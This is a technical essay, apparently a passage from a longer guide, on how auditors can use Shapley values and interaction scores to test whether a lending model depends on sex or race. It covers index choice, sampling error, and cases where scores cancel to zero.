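Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions among three or more features, then second-order n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores under the marginal rule all equal the pure effects. The choice among these indices therefore matters only to the extent that the model has such interactions. The auditor usually can't rule them out, since many standard models have them. For example, a random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order.

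### Which index should an auditor use?

The inventors of these indices have each published an example that makes a rival index look bad. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote. In lending terms, suppose a model flags anyone with at least two of three risk markers, and the applicant has all three while the baseline has none. No marker triggers a flag alone, yet the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero, because the pair's interaction effect is +1 when the third marker is absent and −1 when it is present, and these average to zero. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single marker zero. Second-order Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each pair zero and each single marker ⅓. Depending on the index, an auditor could truthfully describe this model as "all interaction" or "no pairwise interaction".

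Tsai and colleagues respond with the example of a team of 11 people. One person alone produces nothing. In any larger team, each member adds one unit and each pair loses 0.2 through friction. A team of five produces 3 units, but the full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each person zero and divides the full team's output of zero equally among the pairs, so every pair also scores zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is much closer to how the team works.

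Neither argument settles which index an auditor should use. Shapley-Taylor's single-feature score is the difference between two coalition values, which is easy to explain to a bank or a court. Faith-Shap is better if the auditor wants a short summary that approximates the values of all the coalitions. The Shapley interaction index is the hardest to defend as a division of the prediction, because its scores don't add up to the prediction.

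Two simpler numbers are worth reporting for any pair that includes the protected attribute, whichever index the auditor picks. These are the pure effect, which is the pair's interaction when every other feature is absent, and what Fumagalli and colleagues call the full effect, when every other feature is present. In the three-way example they are 0 and 0.6, which shows that a third feature is involved. Computing both takes eight coalition values, or at most 800 queries with 100 background records. The full effect also uses the least artificial hybrids, since it replaces only the two features in question.

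A higher order would put fewer effects in the wrong place, but it needs more precise estimates. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial functions, each consisting of a single three-way or seven-way effect, with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for the value function. Too few samples produced spurious lower-order effects, which in an audit could look like an effect of sex alone. With enough samples, they measured the three-way effect precisely. They reliably detected the seven-way effect but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples.

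### How the form encodes age and race

Before choosing the background data or the interaction index, someone has to decide what counts as one feature and which values it can take. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much that decision affects SHAP explanations. They used census survey records from Virginia, with 46,144 people for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 and 25,524 for predicting public health insurance coverage.

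In their first experiment, they grouped ages into buckets, retrained the income model for each grouping, and recalculated the Shapley values. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. Some of this may reflect real changes in the retrained models.

The second experiment removes that doubt, because Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the inputs to the explanation. Over 300 rounds, an optimizer chose age boundaries that lowered age's rank. The researchers also required the scores to add up to the model's original decision for at least as many people as with equal-width buckets. That share was 88.6% in the worst case, with two buckets on the income data, and above 91% in all other cases. For race, they merged categories by hand. Merging Black and White people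 into one category reduced the importance of race to near zero on the insurance data, while the scores still matched the original decision for 98% of people.

If the explanation represents everyone from 30 to 49 by a single age, replacing a 32-year-old's age with a 45-year-old's doesn't change the model's input, so the coalition values don't reflect any difference in how the model treats the two ages. Hwang and colleagues measured single-feature scores, but every interaction index uses the same coalition values and so has the same weakness.

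Many models store race as several yes-or-no columns, one per category. If the auditor treats each column as a separate feature, some hybrids will have two races and others none, and the columns will show interactions with each other. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' scores to get a total for race. That total may not equal the score race would get as one feature, so replacing all the columns together is safer. The auditor should also submit exact ages and the original race categories wherever the bank's interface accepts them.

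### Fixing the choices before the first query

Three replacement rules, four indices and two encodings of race give 24 possible sets of scores for one applicant. An auditor who sees them all before choosing can find support for almost any conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. In the example with ten records, a critic of the bank could report an interaction of +16, and the bank could reply with −8. Neither would have made an error, and the auditor could defend choosing one figure over the other only by showing that they had made the choice before seeing the results.

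The auditor should therefore write down the following before querying the model:

- the claim under test and the replacement rule that fits it
- the source of the background records, how many to draw, and how to draw them
- the index and its order
- the encoding of every feature, with the protected attribute as a single feature
- which applicants to explain, and what size of score to report as a finding

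A dated copy of the settings with a regulator or another third party is enough, and the bank doesn't need to see it until the audit is over. The auditor can still try other settings later, as long as they label them as additions in the report.

The entry on background data needs the most detail. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background distribution changes the quantity being estimated, rather than just adding noise to the estimate. This applies even to the common shortcut of compressing the background into a few cluster centers to save queries. *RelShap* (2026), however, treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as having negligible impact when their distributions are similar. The auditor can therefore focus more on which population the background comes from than on which random sample to use.

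That is also why the auditor should draw the records itself. In the four-record example, sex had a Shapley value of 15 points and the interaction was 10. If nine-tenths of the records were for women and nine-tenths were for married people, with sex and marital status still unrelated, those values would fall to 3.8 and 0.4 with no change to the model. A bank could supply such a sample innocently, for example from a product sold mainly to married women, or dishonestly choose it for its effect on the scores.

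An auditor who controls the sample can also make it more informative. When the applicant is a woman, women's records add nothing to the score for sex, so the auditor could use only the two men in the four-record example. This doubles both the Shapley value of sex and the interaction, and halves the number of queries. The written plan has to state this choice too, because a reader who assumed a representative background would mistake the larger scores for a larger penalty.

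## What a non-zero score proves

If the auditor computed the scores with a single baseline or the marginal rule, a non-zero score that involves sex proves that the model uses the sex field. This holds whichever index and background data the auditor chose. The query log will contain two applications that differ only in sex and got different outputs, and the auditor can publish them.

### From a score to a flip pair

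Suppose the bank's model ignores sex on every input the auditor queries. For each background record and each coalition T that leaves out sex, the auditor builds one hybrid for T and another for T plus sex. The two hybrids differ at most in the sex field, so the model gives them the same output. Averaging over the records gives v(T+i) = v(T) for every such T, where i stands for sex.

Now rearrange the pairwise difference for sex and another feature j:

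[v(T+ij) − v(T+j)] − [v(T+i) − v(T)]

Only sex changes within each bracket, so both brackets are zero. The same regrouping works for larger sets, because every term that includes sex has a matching term of opposite sign without it. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, note that any index satisfying linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom is a weighted sum of such differences. All four indices described earlier therefore give zero to every set that includes sex. Merrick and Taly proved the single-feature case for any background distribution.

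The auditor uses this result in reverse. If a score involving sex is not zero, then at least one bracket is not zero for some coalition and record, and the two hybrids in that bracket are a responsive flip pair.

The score also gives a minimum distance between the two outputs. In a second-order explanation, a pair's score under any of the four indices is a weighted average of pairwise differences. At least one of those differences must be as large as the score, and one of its two brackets must be at least half as large. An interaction score of 10 points therefore guarantees a flip pair whose outputs are at least 5 points apart.

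The actual gap can be much wider. In the four-record example, the interaction of 10 came entirely from the single man's record. Combining his record with the applicant's gives four inputs: a married woman at 50%, and a single woman, a married man and a single man at 10% each. The flip pair is the married woman and the married man, who are 40 points apart. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this gap by submitting those two applications.

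The auditor has to use the same background records with and without sex in the coalition. If the records are redrawn each time, a model that ignores sex can still produce a non-zero score, because the two averages cover different people. Rounding can also make a score slightly non-zero when its true value is zero, so the auditor should compare the model's outputs for the pair directly before reporting anything.

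### Why conditional scores carry no such proof

Merrick and Taly describe a company hiring movers. Of the applicants, 10% are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't lift well, and 50% are men who do. The company's model hires every man and no women, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the marginal rule gives sex a Shapley value of 0.10 and lifting a value of zero. The conditional rule gives each of them 0.05, although lifting has no effect on the model's output.

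The protected attribute can also wrongly receive a non-zero score. Suppose the company instead hires all good lifters and ignores sex. It then hires half of all applicants but five-ninths of the men, so learning that someone is a man raises the expected output. For the same applicant, the conditional Shapley value of sex is about 0.03 and its interaction with lifting is about −0.06, even though no responsive flip pair exists.

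The proof fails under the conditional rule because adding sex to a coalition changes which records the auditor averages. The auditor is then comparing all applicants with male applicants, and the two groups also differ in how well they lift. An auditor who receives scores from a developer needs to know which rule produced them before treating a non-zero score as proof.

### What the score leaves open

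A responsive pair may include someone who isn't in the data. Merrick and Taly's second model hires only men who are good lifters. For such a man, the marginal interaction between sex and lifting is 0.1, and the only responsive pair compares him with a woman who is a good lifter, but the data contains no such woman. The score proves that the software contains the rule, but not that any applicant has lost a job because of it. The auditor can search the records for each member of the pair and report whether both, one or neither appears.

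The sign of a score is also a poor guide to how the model treats a particular applicant. Suppose a lending model gives single women a 60% chance of default, single men 10%, married men 20% and married women 10%, and the background has one record of each kind. For a married woman, the Shapley value of sex is +2.5 points, even though the model gives her a lower chance of default than it gives a married man. The score is positive because some hybrids combine her sex with single status, and the model penalizes single women heavily.

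*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive score for a numerical feature such as age does not imply that raising the feature slightly would raise the output. The theorem covers methods, including Shapley values, whose scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the background average, and which treat each feature on its own when the model has no interactions. For a class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the score can't do better than random guessing about the model's behavior near the applicant, because a model can behave in any way there and still get any score, depending on what it does farther away.

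Scores can mislead even for very simple models. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under certain backgrounds, the score at x = 1 and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on real datasets and found that SHAP did about as well as guessing at identifying whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output.

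These results are compatible with the proof above, because Bilodeau and colleagues ask what happens close to one person, whereas a non-zero score shows only that the feature matters somewhere among the hybrids. That is enough to establish that the model uses sex, but not to tell an applicant what would have happened to her had her sex been different.

A responsive pair also does not settle whether the bank has broken the law. A difference between 10.0% and 10.1% may never affect a loan if the bank refuses applicants only above 20%. The bank may also have added the sex field to stop maternity leave from counting against women, in which case the pair is responsive because of that correction. Fairness criteria require different kinds of irrelevance, as Raskutti and colleagues argue, so a court or regulator would still have to decide which kind the law requires.

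### How many queries it takes to measure a score

So far the scores have been exact. With 20 features, an exact Shapley interaction score for one pair needs all 1,048,576 coalition values, so in practice the auditor estimates it. A simple method uses four queries per sample:

1. Pick a size t at random from 0 to d − 2, where d is the number of features, with every size equally likely.
2. Pick a coalition T of that size at random from the features other than sex and j.
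3. Pick a background record at random.
4. Query the hybrids for T, T+i, T+j and T+ij, and calculate D = f(T+ij) − f(T+i) − f(T+j) + f(T), where f(T) means the output for the hybrid that T produces.

The average of D over many samples is an unbiased estimate of the score, because the index gives every coalition size the same total weight and divides that weight equally among the coalitions of that size.

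If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, D lies between −2 and 2, a range of width r = 4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded values can stray from its expected value, says that after m samples

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/r²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = r² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = 8 ln(2/δ)/ε²

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, m is 8 × 3.689/0.0025, which rounds up to 11,805 samples, or 47,220 queries. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) used the same inequality for single-feature Shapley values, which need fewer queries because each sample takes only two and its result lies between −1 and 1. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) warns against underestimating the range of a feature's contributions,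 which can be twice the range of the outputs because a contribution can be negative.

| Quantity, at 95% confidence | Margin of error | Samples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Shapley value | 5 points | 2,952 | 5,904 |
| One interaction score | 5 points | 11,805 | 47,220 |
| One interaction score | 1 point | 295,111 | 1,180,444 |

The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a model with 200 fields needs no more samples than one with ten. A margin of five points is already wide for a score like the 10 in the four-record example, and narrowing it to one point requires 25 times as many samples, which multiplies the cost by 25.

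The auditor needs all these queries only to measure the size of the score. A single sample with a non-zero D proves that the model depends on sex, because every D is zero if the model does not use sex, though it may take many samples to find one. The proof holds even if the true score is zero because positive and negative differences cancel, and the sample average is non-zero only by chance.

The size and sign of a score are much less certain. Using 100 background records, Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of hourly bike rentals and got a score of −10 for the hour of day, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first estimate probably had the wrong sign, but it was still good evidence that the model used the hour.

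Their intervals use the spread of the sampled values instead of the worst case. Each interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. If D has a standard deviation of 0.2, a margin of 0.05 takes only 62 samples, or 248 queries. This formula is an approximation and can fail badly when the model rarely responds to sex. If D is non-zero in one sample out of 1,000, there is a 94% chance that all 62 values are zero. The auditor would then report a score of zero with a margin of error of zero, even though the model uses sex.

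An empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured spread but adds an allowance for rare, large values. A standard version needs about 1,240 samples in the same case, or roughly 5,000 queries. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) develops bounds of this kind that remain valid however often the auditor checks the running average, so the auditor can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

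### Cheaper estimators and their guarantees

The four-query method uses all its queries on one pair, while SHAP-IQ, the estimator from Fumagalli and colleagues, uses the same queries for every pair. Its estimates are unbiased, and the chance of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of sampled coalitions and σ² is the variance of the weighted values. The auditor has to estimate σ² from the sample.

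SVARM-IQ, the method from Kolpaczki and colleagues, reduces that variance by grouping the sampled coalitions. For each pair of features, it groups coalitions by size and by whether they contain both features, one or the other, or neither, then averages within each group. Values in the same group tend to be similar, so fewer samples are enough. They tested it on an image classifier with 16 image patches as features. With 5,000 of the 65,536 coalition values, its scores were almost indistinguishable by eye from the exact ones. The error bound depends on the variance within each group, which the auditor again has to estimate. A second bound uses Hoeffding's inequality and the range of values in each group.

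Newer methods fit a simple model to the sampled coalition values. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees, calculates the trees' interaction scores exactly, and can then estimate a correction for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than the best earlier methods, with both small and large budgets. Uncorrected scores describe the trees and may be biased. The correction makes the scores exact once the auditor has queried every coalition, but it adds noise that grows with the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features, which would include many lending models.

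For single-feature scores, *PolySHAP* (2026) extends KernelSHAP by adding interaction terms to its regression. It guarantees that the required sample grows roughly in line with the number of terms, but the formula leaves out the constants, so an auditor can't use it to calculate a number of queries. *Adalina* (2026) gives constants for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. For 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, its formula requires about 707,000 coalition values to keep the combined error of all 20 Shapley values below 0.05 with 95% confidence, which is about two-thirds of the number needed for an exact calculation. Researchers measure much smaller errors in practice than these worst-case guarantees allow, but an auditor who needs a defensible bound may still have to use the larger sample.

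Papers in this literature usually count coalition values instead of queries, so readers can easily underestimate how many queries an audit needs. With 100 background records, a lending audit that used the same 5,000 evaluations as the SVARM-IQ experiment would need up to 500,000 queries.

With the faster estimators, a non-zero score is also no longer direct proof of dependence. SHAP-IQ may sample a coalition that contains sex without sampling the same coalition minus sex, so the terms need not cancel even if the model ignores sex. Thies and colleagues note that the ProxySHAP correction is generally non-zero for every set of features. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) allows for such errors in its definition of a good estimate. When the true Shapley value is zero, the estimate only has to be small. A reported interaction of 0.004 between sex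 and income might therefore be pure noise.

The auditor can fix this with little extra work by taking the hybrids already in the log, changing the sex field in each, and querying the new versions. Every hybrid then has a partner, and if the model's output differs within even one pair, the auditor has a proof rather than an estimate. The fast estimator is still useful because it helps the auditor decide where to look.

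### Nineteen pairs, nineteen chances of a false alarm

A model with 20 features has 19 pairs that include the protected attribute. Suppose the auditor uses SHAP-IQ and calculates a 95% interval for each pair's interaction score. If all 19 true scores are zero and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. An auditor who reported only the pairs whose intervals exclude zero would then be accusing the bank based on noise.

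The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the 19 intervals, giving each 0.05/19. The chance of any mistake then stays below 5%, even if the scores share queries and their errors are related. In the Hoeffding formula, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(38/δ), so the four-query method needs 21,227 samples per pair for the same five-point margin, up from 11,805. All 19 pairs together require about 1.6 million queries, though reusing some queries across pairs would reduce the total.

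The number of samples needed for each score grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Explaining 100 applicants instead of one raises the number of comparisons from 19 to 1,900, but the samples needed for each score rise only to about 36,000. The total number of samples grows much more, since there are 100 times as many scores to estimate.

It is harder to show that sex and marital status have the largest interaction, because the auditor must compare scores with each other as well as with zero. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that when researchers rank d features by comparing every pair of them, the usual corrections inflate the p-values by a factor that grows with d², which drastically reduces the chance of detecting real differences. An audit of one protected attribute rarely needs such a ranking. The auditor can name the 19 pairs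 that include the attribute in the written plan and leave the other 171 out of the correction.

Responsive flip pairs need no correction for the number of combinations tried, because a deterministic model that ignores sex cannot produce one. The correction does apply to statements about the size of a score and to estimates that the auditor hasn't yet backed with a pair. If the auditor uses a first run to pick out the largest scores, they should measure those again with fresh queries, because noise has often exaggerated the scores that look largest.

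## What a zero or small score proves

A score of zero for sex does not show that the model ignores sex, because positive and negative differences can cancel in the average. But researchers do read zeros that way. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measure of survival. Raskutti and colleagues would say that this confuses the null claim the analyst wants to establish (no effect) with the one that a zero score identifies (a particular average is zero).

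### A zero that the pair scores expose

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct yes-or-no models in which a feature matters but has a Shapley value of exactly zero. In lending terms, their smallest example is a bank that approves men who have a permanent job and women who have a co-signer. The background has eight records, one for each combination of sex, job and co-signer, and the applicant is a woman who has both a permanent job and a co-signer.

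| Other features in the coalition | v without sex (%) | v with sex (%) | Effect of adding sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Permanent job | 75 | 50 | −25 |
| Co-signer | 75 | 100 | +25 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The −25 and the +25 have equal weight, so the Shapley value of sex is zero. Yet sex decides which of the other two fields the bank looks at. The bank refuses a woman with a permanent job and no co-signer but lends to a man with the same application.

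In this case the interaction scores prove that the model depends on sex. The score is −25 for sex and job, and +25 for sex and co-signer. An auditor who computed only Shapley values would have missed this dependence.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for every odd number of features from three upward. For 11 features, their construction gives at least 2³² − 2 of them, about 4.3 billion. That is a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible yes-or-no models with 11 yes-or-no features, but Huang and Marques-Silva call this lower bound loose, so it gives little indication of how often an auditor would encounter such a model.

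### A cancellation that also hides the pairs

Opposite effects can also cancel within a pair's score. Suppose the model has three yes-or-no inputs: sex, marital status and whether the applicant is self-employed. It predicts a 30% chance of default for every man and either 40% or 10% for each woman, depending on her other two inputs.

| Other fields | Man (%) | Woman (%) | Change from man to woman |
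|---|---|---|---|
| Single, salaried | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Married, salaried | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Single, self-employed | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Married, self-employed | 30 | 40 | +10 |

All four flip pairs are responsive. The auditor uses one baseline, an unmarried salaried man, and explains the prediction for a married, self-employed woman. With each field coded as 0 or 1, the baseline is (0,0,0) and the woman is (1,1,1).

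With three features, the Shapley value gives a weight of ⅓ to the effect of sex when both other features are absent, ⅓ when both are present, and ⅙ when only one of them is present. The Shapley value of sex is therefore

⅓(10) + ⅙(−20) + ⅙(−20) + ⅓(10) = 0

For sex and marital status, the pairwise difference is −20 − 10 = −30 when self-employment is absent and 10 − (−20) = +30 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero. Sex and self-employment also score zero, by symmetry.

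Faith-Shap scores are calculated from the pure effects. Sex alone has a pure effect of 10 points, each pair that includes sex has −30, and the three features together have 10 + 20 + 20 + 10 = 60. The formula from Tsai and colleagues adds half of the three-way effect to each pair and subtracts a sixth of it from each single feature. Each pair that includes sex therefore scores −30 + 30 = 0, and sex alone scores 10 − 10 = 0.

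| Index, second order | Sex | Sex and marital status | Sex and self-employment | Marital status | Self-employment | Marital status and self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| n-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 30 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 30 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first three rows are misleading. They attribute the whole 10-point gap between the applicant and the baseline to marital status and self-employment, which the bank may be allowed to use. But those two fields change the output only when the applicant is a woman.

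With three features and a single baseline, all three scores involving sex are zero only if the effects of sex are in the ratio 1 : −2 : −2 : 1. A model trained in good faith is unlikely to match that ratio exactly, but one that comes close will have scores close to zero. The effects can also be much larger than in this example, since outputs run from 0% to 100%. All three scores can be zero even when changing only sex changes the applicant's own estimate by 50 points and some other applicants' estimates by 100 points.

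### What reveals the hidden effect

Shapley-Taylor reveals the dependence because Dhamdhere and colleagues' interaction distribution axiom keeps the 60-point effect from offsetting the 10 points due to sex alone.

Shapley-Taylor can also miss a model's use of sex. Suppose being a woman does not change the estimate for single salaried applicants, raises it by 20 for applicants who are either married or self-employed but not both, and lowers it by 20 for applicants who are both. The second-order Shapley-Taylor scores involving sex are then all zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives −10 for each of the two pairs that include sex. Switching to Shapley-Taylor therefore changes which models an auditor can miss.

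In the original example, the auditor has three other ways to find the problem:

- Report the three-way effect, which is 60 points.
- Report the pure and full effects of each pair instead of an average. For sex and marital status they are −30 and +30.
- Explain someone else. For a single salaried woman, (1,0,0), only sex differs from the baseline, so its Shapley value is 10. For a married salaried woman, it is −5, and the interaction is −30.

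The auditor may already have the proof without knowing it, because computing the scores exactly requires all eight outputs, which include the four responsive pairs. Before reporting a zero, the auditor should therefore search the query log for pairs that differ only in sex.

### Ten scores and 512 effects

Effects can cancel in more ways when a model has more features. In a model with ten features, the other nine can each be present or absent when sex joins the coalition, so sex has 2⁹ = 512 context effects, one for each combination. A second-order explanation has only ten scores that involve sex, one for sex itself and nine for its pairs. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 effects. Setting all ten scores to zero gives ten equations in 512 unknowns, which leaves at least 502 independent ways for the effects to vary.

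Third-order scores add 36 equations but leave at least 466 degrees of freedom. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that an exact decomposition requires all ten orders of n-Shapley values. The decomposition also requires 1,024 coalition values. With a single baseline, an auditor who has collected them has already queried all 512 flip pairs and can compare the outputs without computing any scores.

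A Shapley value of zero proves more if being a woman never lowers the model's estimate. Every context effect is then zero or positive, so they must all be zero. A bank might build its model to have this property, but the auditor would have to trust the bank's claim or check it by querying flip pairs.

### Why one score says so little about nearby inputs

The random-guessing theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues sets a more general limit for features such as age or income, which can take many values. Suppose the applicant is 40, and the auditor wants to know whether the model responds to age between 35 and 45. The theorem makes two assumptions about the setting:

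- The background includes some ages outside that range. One record is enough.
- The model could be any function that follows a given pattern inside the range and straight lines outside it. Reasonably large neural networks of a standard kind can represent all such functions.

Shapley values under the marginal rule meet the theorem's conditions on the scores.

Now suppose the auditor uses any rule, possibly a random one, that turns the score into a verdict of "flat" or "rising". The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of answering "flat" over all models that are flat in the range. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "rising" over all models that rise there in a specified way. The theorem states that

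specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with 50% for each, so no rule based on the score can guarantee more than guessing does.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same score. In the table, the background has three people, aged 25, 40 and 60, and age is the only feature that affects the output.

| Model | Output at 25 (%) | At 35 | At 40 | At 45 | At 60 | Background average | Score for age at 40 |
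|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rising from 35 to 45, then level | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Flat to 45, then falling | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| Rising from 35 to 45, then falling | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 15 | +5 |

The score is the output at 40 minus the background average. Changing the slope of the line beyond 45 changes the score but not the outputs between 35 and 45, and the right slope can produce any score. The first two models both score zero, so a rule based only on the score must treat them alike, and any gain in sensitivity comes with an equal loss of specificity.

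The theorem strictly applies only to models whose output can be any number. A default risk must stay between 0% and 100%, which rules out some combinations of slopes and scores. But the models in the table stay well within those limits, and the second is quite ordinary. Older people get higher estimates, and someone in the middle of the age range gets a score of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues add that the result holds even if the auditor knows a limit on how steeply the model can change. Knowing this limit does help an auditor who queries the model directly at random values near the applicant, because the chance of missing an effect of a given size then falls toward zero as the number of queries grows.

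### Why interaction scores do not get around the theorem

The theorem is about single-feature scores, but the proof in the paper's appendix shows that interaction scores under the marginal rule can't separate the flat models from the rising ones either. The constructed models contain no interactions, since they depend on a single feature when the question is about one feature and are sums of one-feature functions when it is about several.

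Models of this kind have no interactions, so under the marginal or single-baseline rule, every interaction score is zero for all four models in the table, whatever the index or order. The auditor still cannot distinguish between the flat and rising models with the same Shapley value for age. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional rule to future work, though they expect similar results.

The construction requires a feature with enough values that some can be "near" the applicant and others far away. According to the paper, the proof extends to discrete features with "more than a few distinct values". It does not extend to a yes-or-no attribute. If a model depends on sex alone, a woman's score for sex is the difference between the outputs for women and men, multiplied by the share of men in the background. If the background includes any men, that score is zero only if the two outputs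 are the same. A model that depends on sex can therefore produce a zero score for it only through interactions that cancel, as in the example with marital status and self-employment.

A Shapley value of zero can mislead even when the model has no interactions, if the feature has at least three categories, as race usually does. Suppose a model uses only race and gives groups A, B and C estimates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the background data has equal numbers from each group. For an applicant from group B, the Shapley value of race is her estimate of 20% minus the background average of 20%, which is zero, and interaction scores of every order are also zero. Yet her estimate would change if the auditor replaced her race with either of the others. The Shapley values for people in groups A and C are −10 and +10 percentage points, so explaining the estimate for even one person from either group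 would reveal that the model uses race.

### Zero for every real applicant

Explaining more people does not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that it is not safe to conclude that a feature is unimportant even if its Shapley value is exactly zero for everyone in the data. Researchers in many sciences draw this conclusion when the average of a feature's absolute Shapley values over their whole dataset is merely small.

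Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, in which the data points form a ring when plotted. On the ring, the model's output clearly changes with the first feature, but that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point. This is possible because many of the hybrids fall inside or outside the ring, where there are no data. The researchers chose the model's outputs there to make the first feature's scores on the ring zero.

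They found the outputs by linear programming, a method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints, which applies because Shapley values are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid, required the Shapley value to be zero in every cell that contains data, and maximized the difference between two cells that differ only in the first feature. They also found smaller examples this way, including one on a three-by-three grid with data in only four cells.

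A similar model, which uses race and district, is small enough to check by hand. The real applicants are split equally among the four cells in bold.

| Model output (%) | North | Center | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | **50** | 10 |
| Group B | **40** | 40 | **40** |
| Group C | 70 | **30** | 70 |

Of two real applicants from the center, the one in group A gets 50% and the one in group C gets 30%. For the applicant in group A, the background average is 40%. Adding her race alone to the coalition lowers the average to 30%, because half of the background is from the north or south, where the model gives group A only 10%. Adding her race after her district raises the average from 40% to 50%. The Shapley value of race is the average of −10 and +10 percentage points, which is zero. The same calculation gives zero for the other three kinds of real applicant.

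The interaction between race and district is +20 for the applicant in group A and −20 for the applicant in group C, so an auditor who computed pair scores would find the dependence. With more features, the pair scores could also cancel.

The change in coalition value from adding race when every other feature is already present cannot mislead in this way. It equals the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction after replacing only her race. If this change is zero for every real applicant, each prediction equals an average that does not depend on the applicant's own race, so two real applicants who differ only in race must get the same output. In the example, the change is +10 for the applicant in group A and −10 for the applicant in group C.

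### The extended distribution

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repair the averaging method by having the auditor explain cases from an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own frequencies but is drawn independently of the others. In the race and district example, this distribution covers all nine cells, while the real applicants occupy four.

The first positive result concerns all combinations of feature values that can occur under the extended distribution. A feature's Shapley value is zero for every one of these combinations if and only if the model's output never depends on that feature anywhere among them. This holds whether the background is the original data or the extended distribution. Since real applicants are among the combinations, the conclusion covers them too.

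The proof writes the Shapley value of race as A − B, where A is a weighted average of the values of coalitions that include race, and B is the same average for coalitions without race. B never depends on the applicant's race, so if A − B is zero everywhere, A cannot depend on it either. The hard step is getting from A back to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the operation that turns a model into A is reversible, and that reversing it cannot introduce a dependence on race. This works partly because A includes the model's own output, with a weight of 1/d for a model with d features.

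To use the extended distribution in practice, the auditor only has to shuffle the data:

1. Put the records in a table, with one row per person and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column separately.
3. Use the shuffled rows both as the background data and as the people to explain.
4. Average the absolute Shapley values of the protected attribute.

If race takes up several columns, the auditor should shuffle them together as one block.

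In the race and district example, the Shapley value of race is −20 or +20 in the four corner cells, which hold a quarter of the extended distribution, and zero in the other five cells. The average absolute score is therefore 5 points on the extended distribution, compared with zero on real applicants. The shuffled rows will include impossible people, such as men who took maternity leave, and the guarantee depends on the model applying the same rule to those rows as to real applications.

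None of this contradicts the theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns inferring a model's behavior near one person from that person's score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the scores of everyone in the extended distribution and conclude only whether the feature matters somewhere in it. The second model in the age table illustrates both results. Its score at 40 is zero even though its output is rising there. Its scores at 25 and 60 are −10 and +10, so the average absolute score is about 6.7 points.

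### How small is small enough?

An auditor will rarely see exact zeros, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small scores. Suppose the model f has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute Shapley value of a feature is at most ε. Both the background and the people explained must come from the extended distribution. Then there is a model g that does not use the feature and satisfies

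E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ d²ε

where X is a random draw from the extended distribution.

The bound is informative only if d²ε is below 0.25, because a model that always outputs 0.5 uses no features and its squared distance from f is never more than 0.25. With ten features, the average absolute Shapley value must be below 0.25 percentage points.

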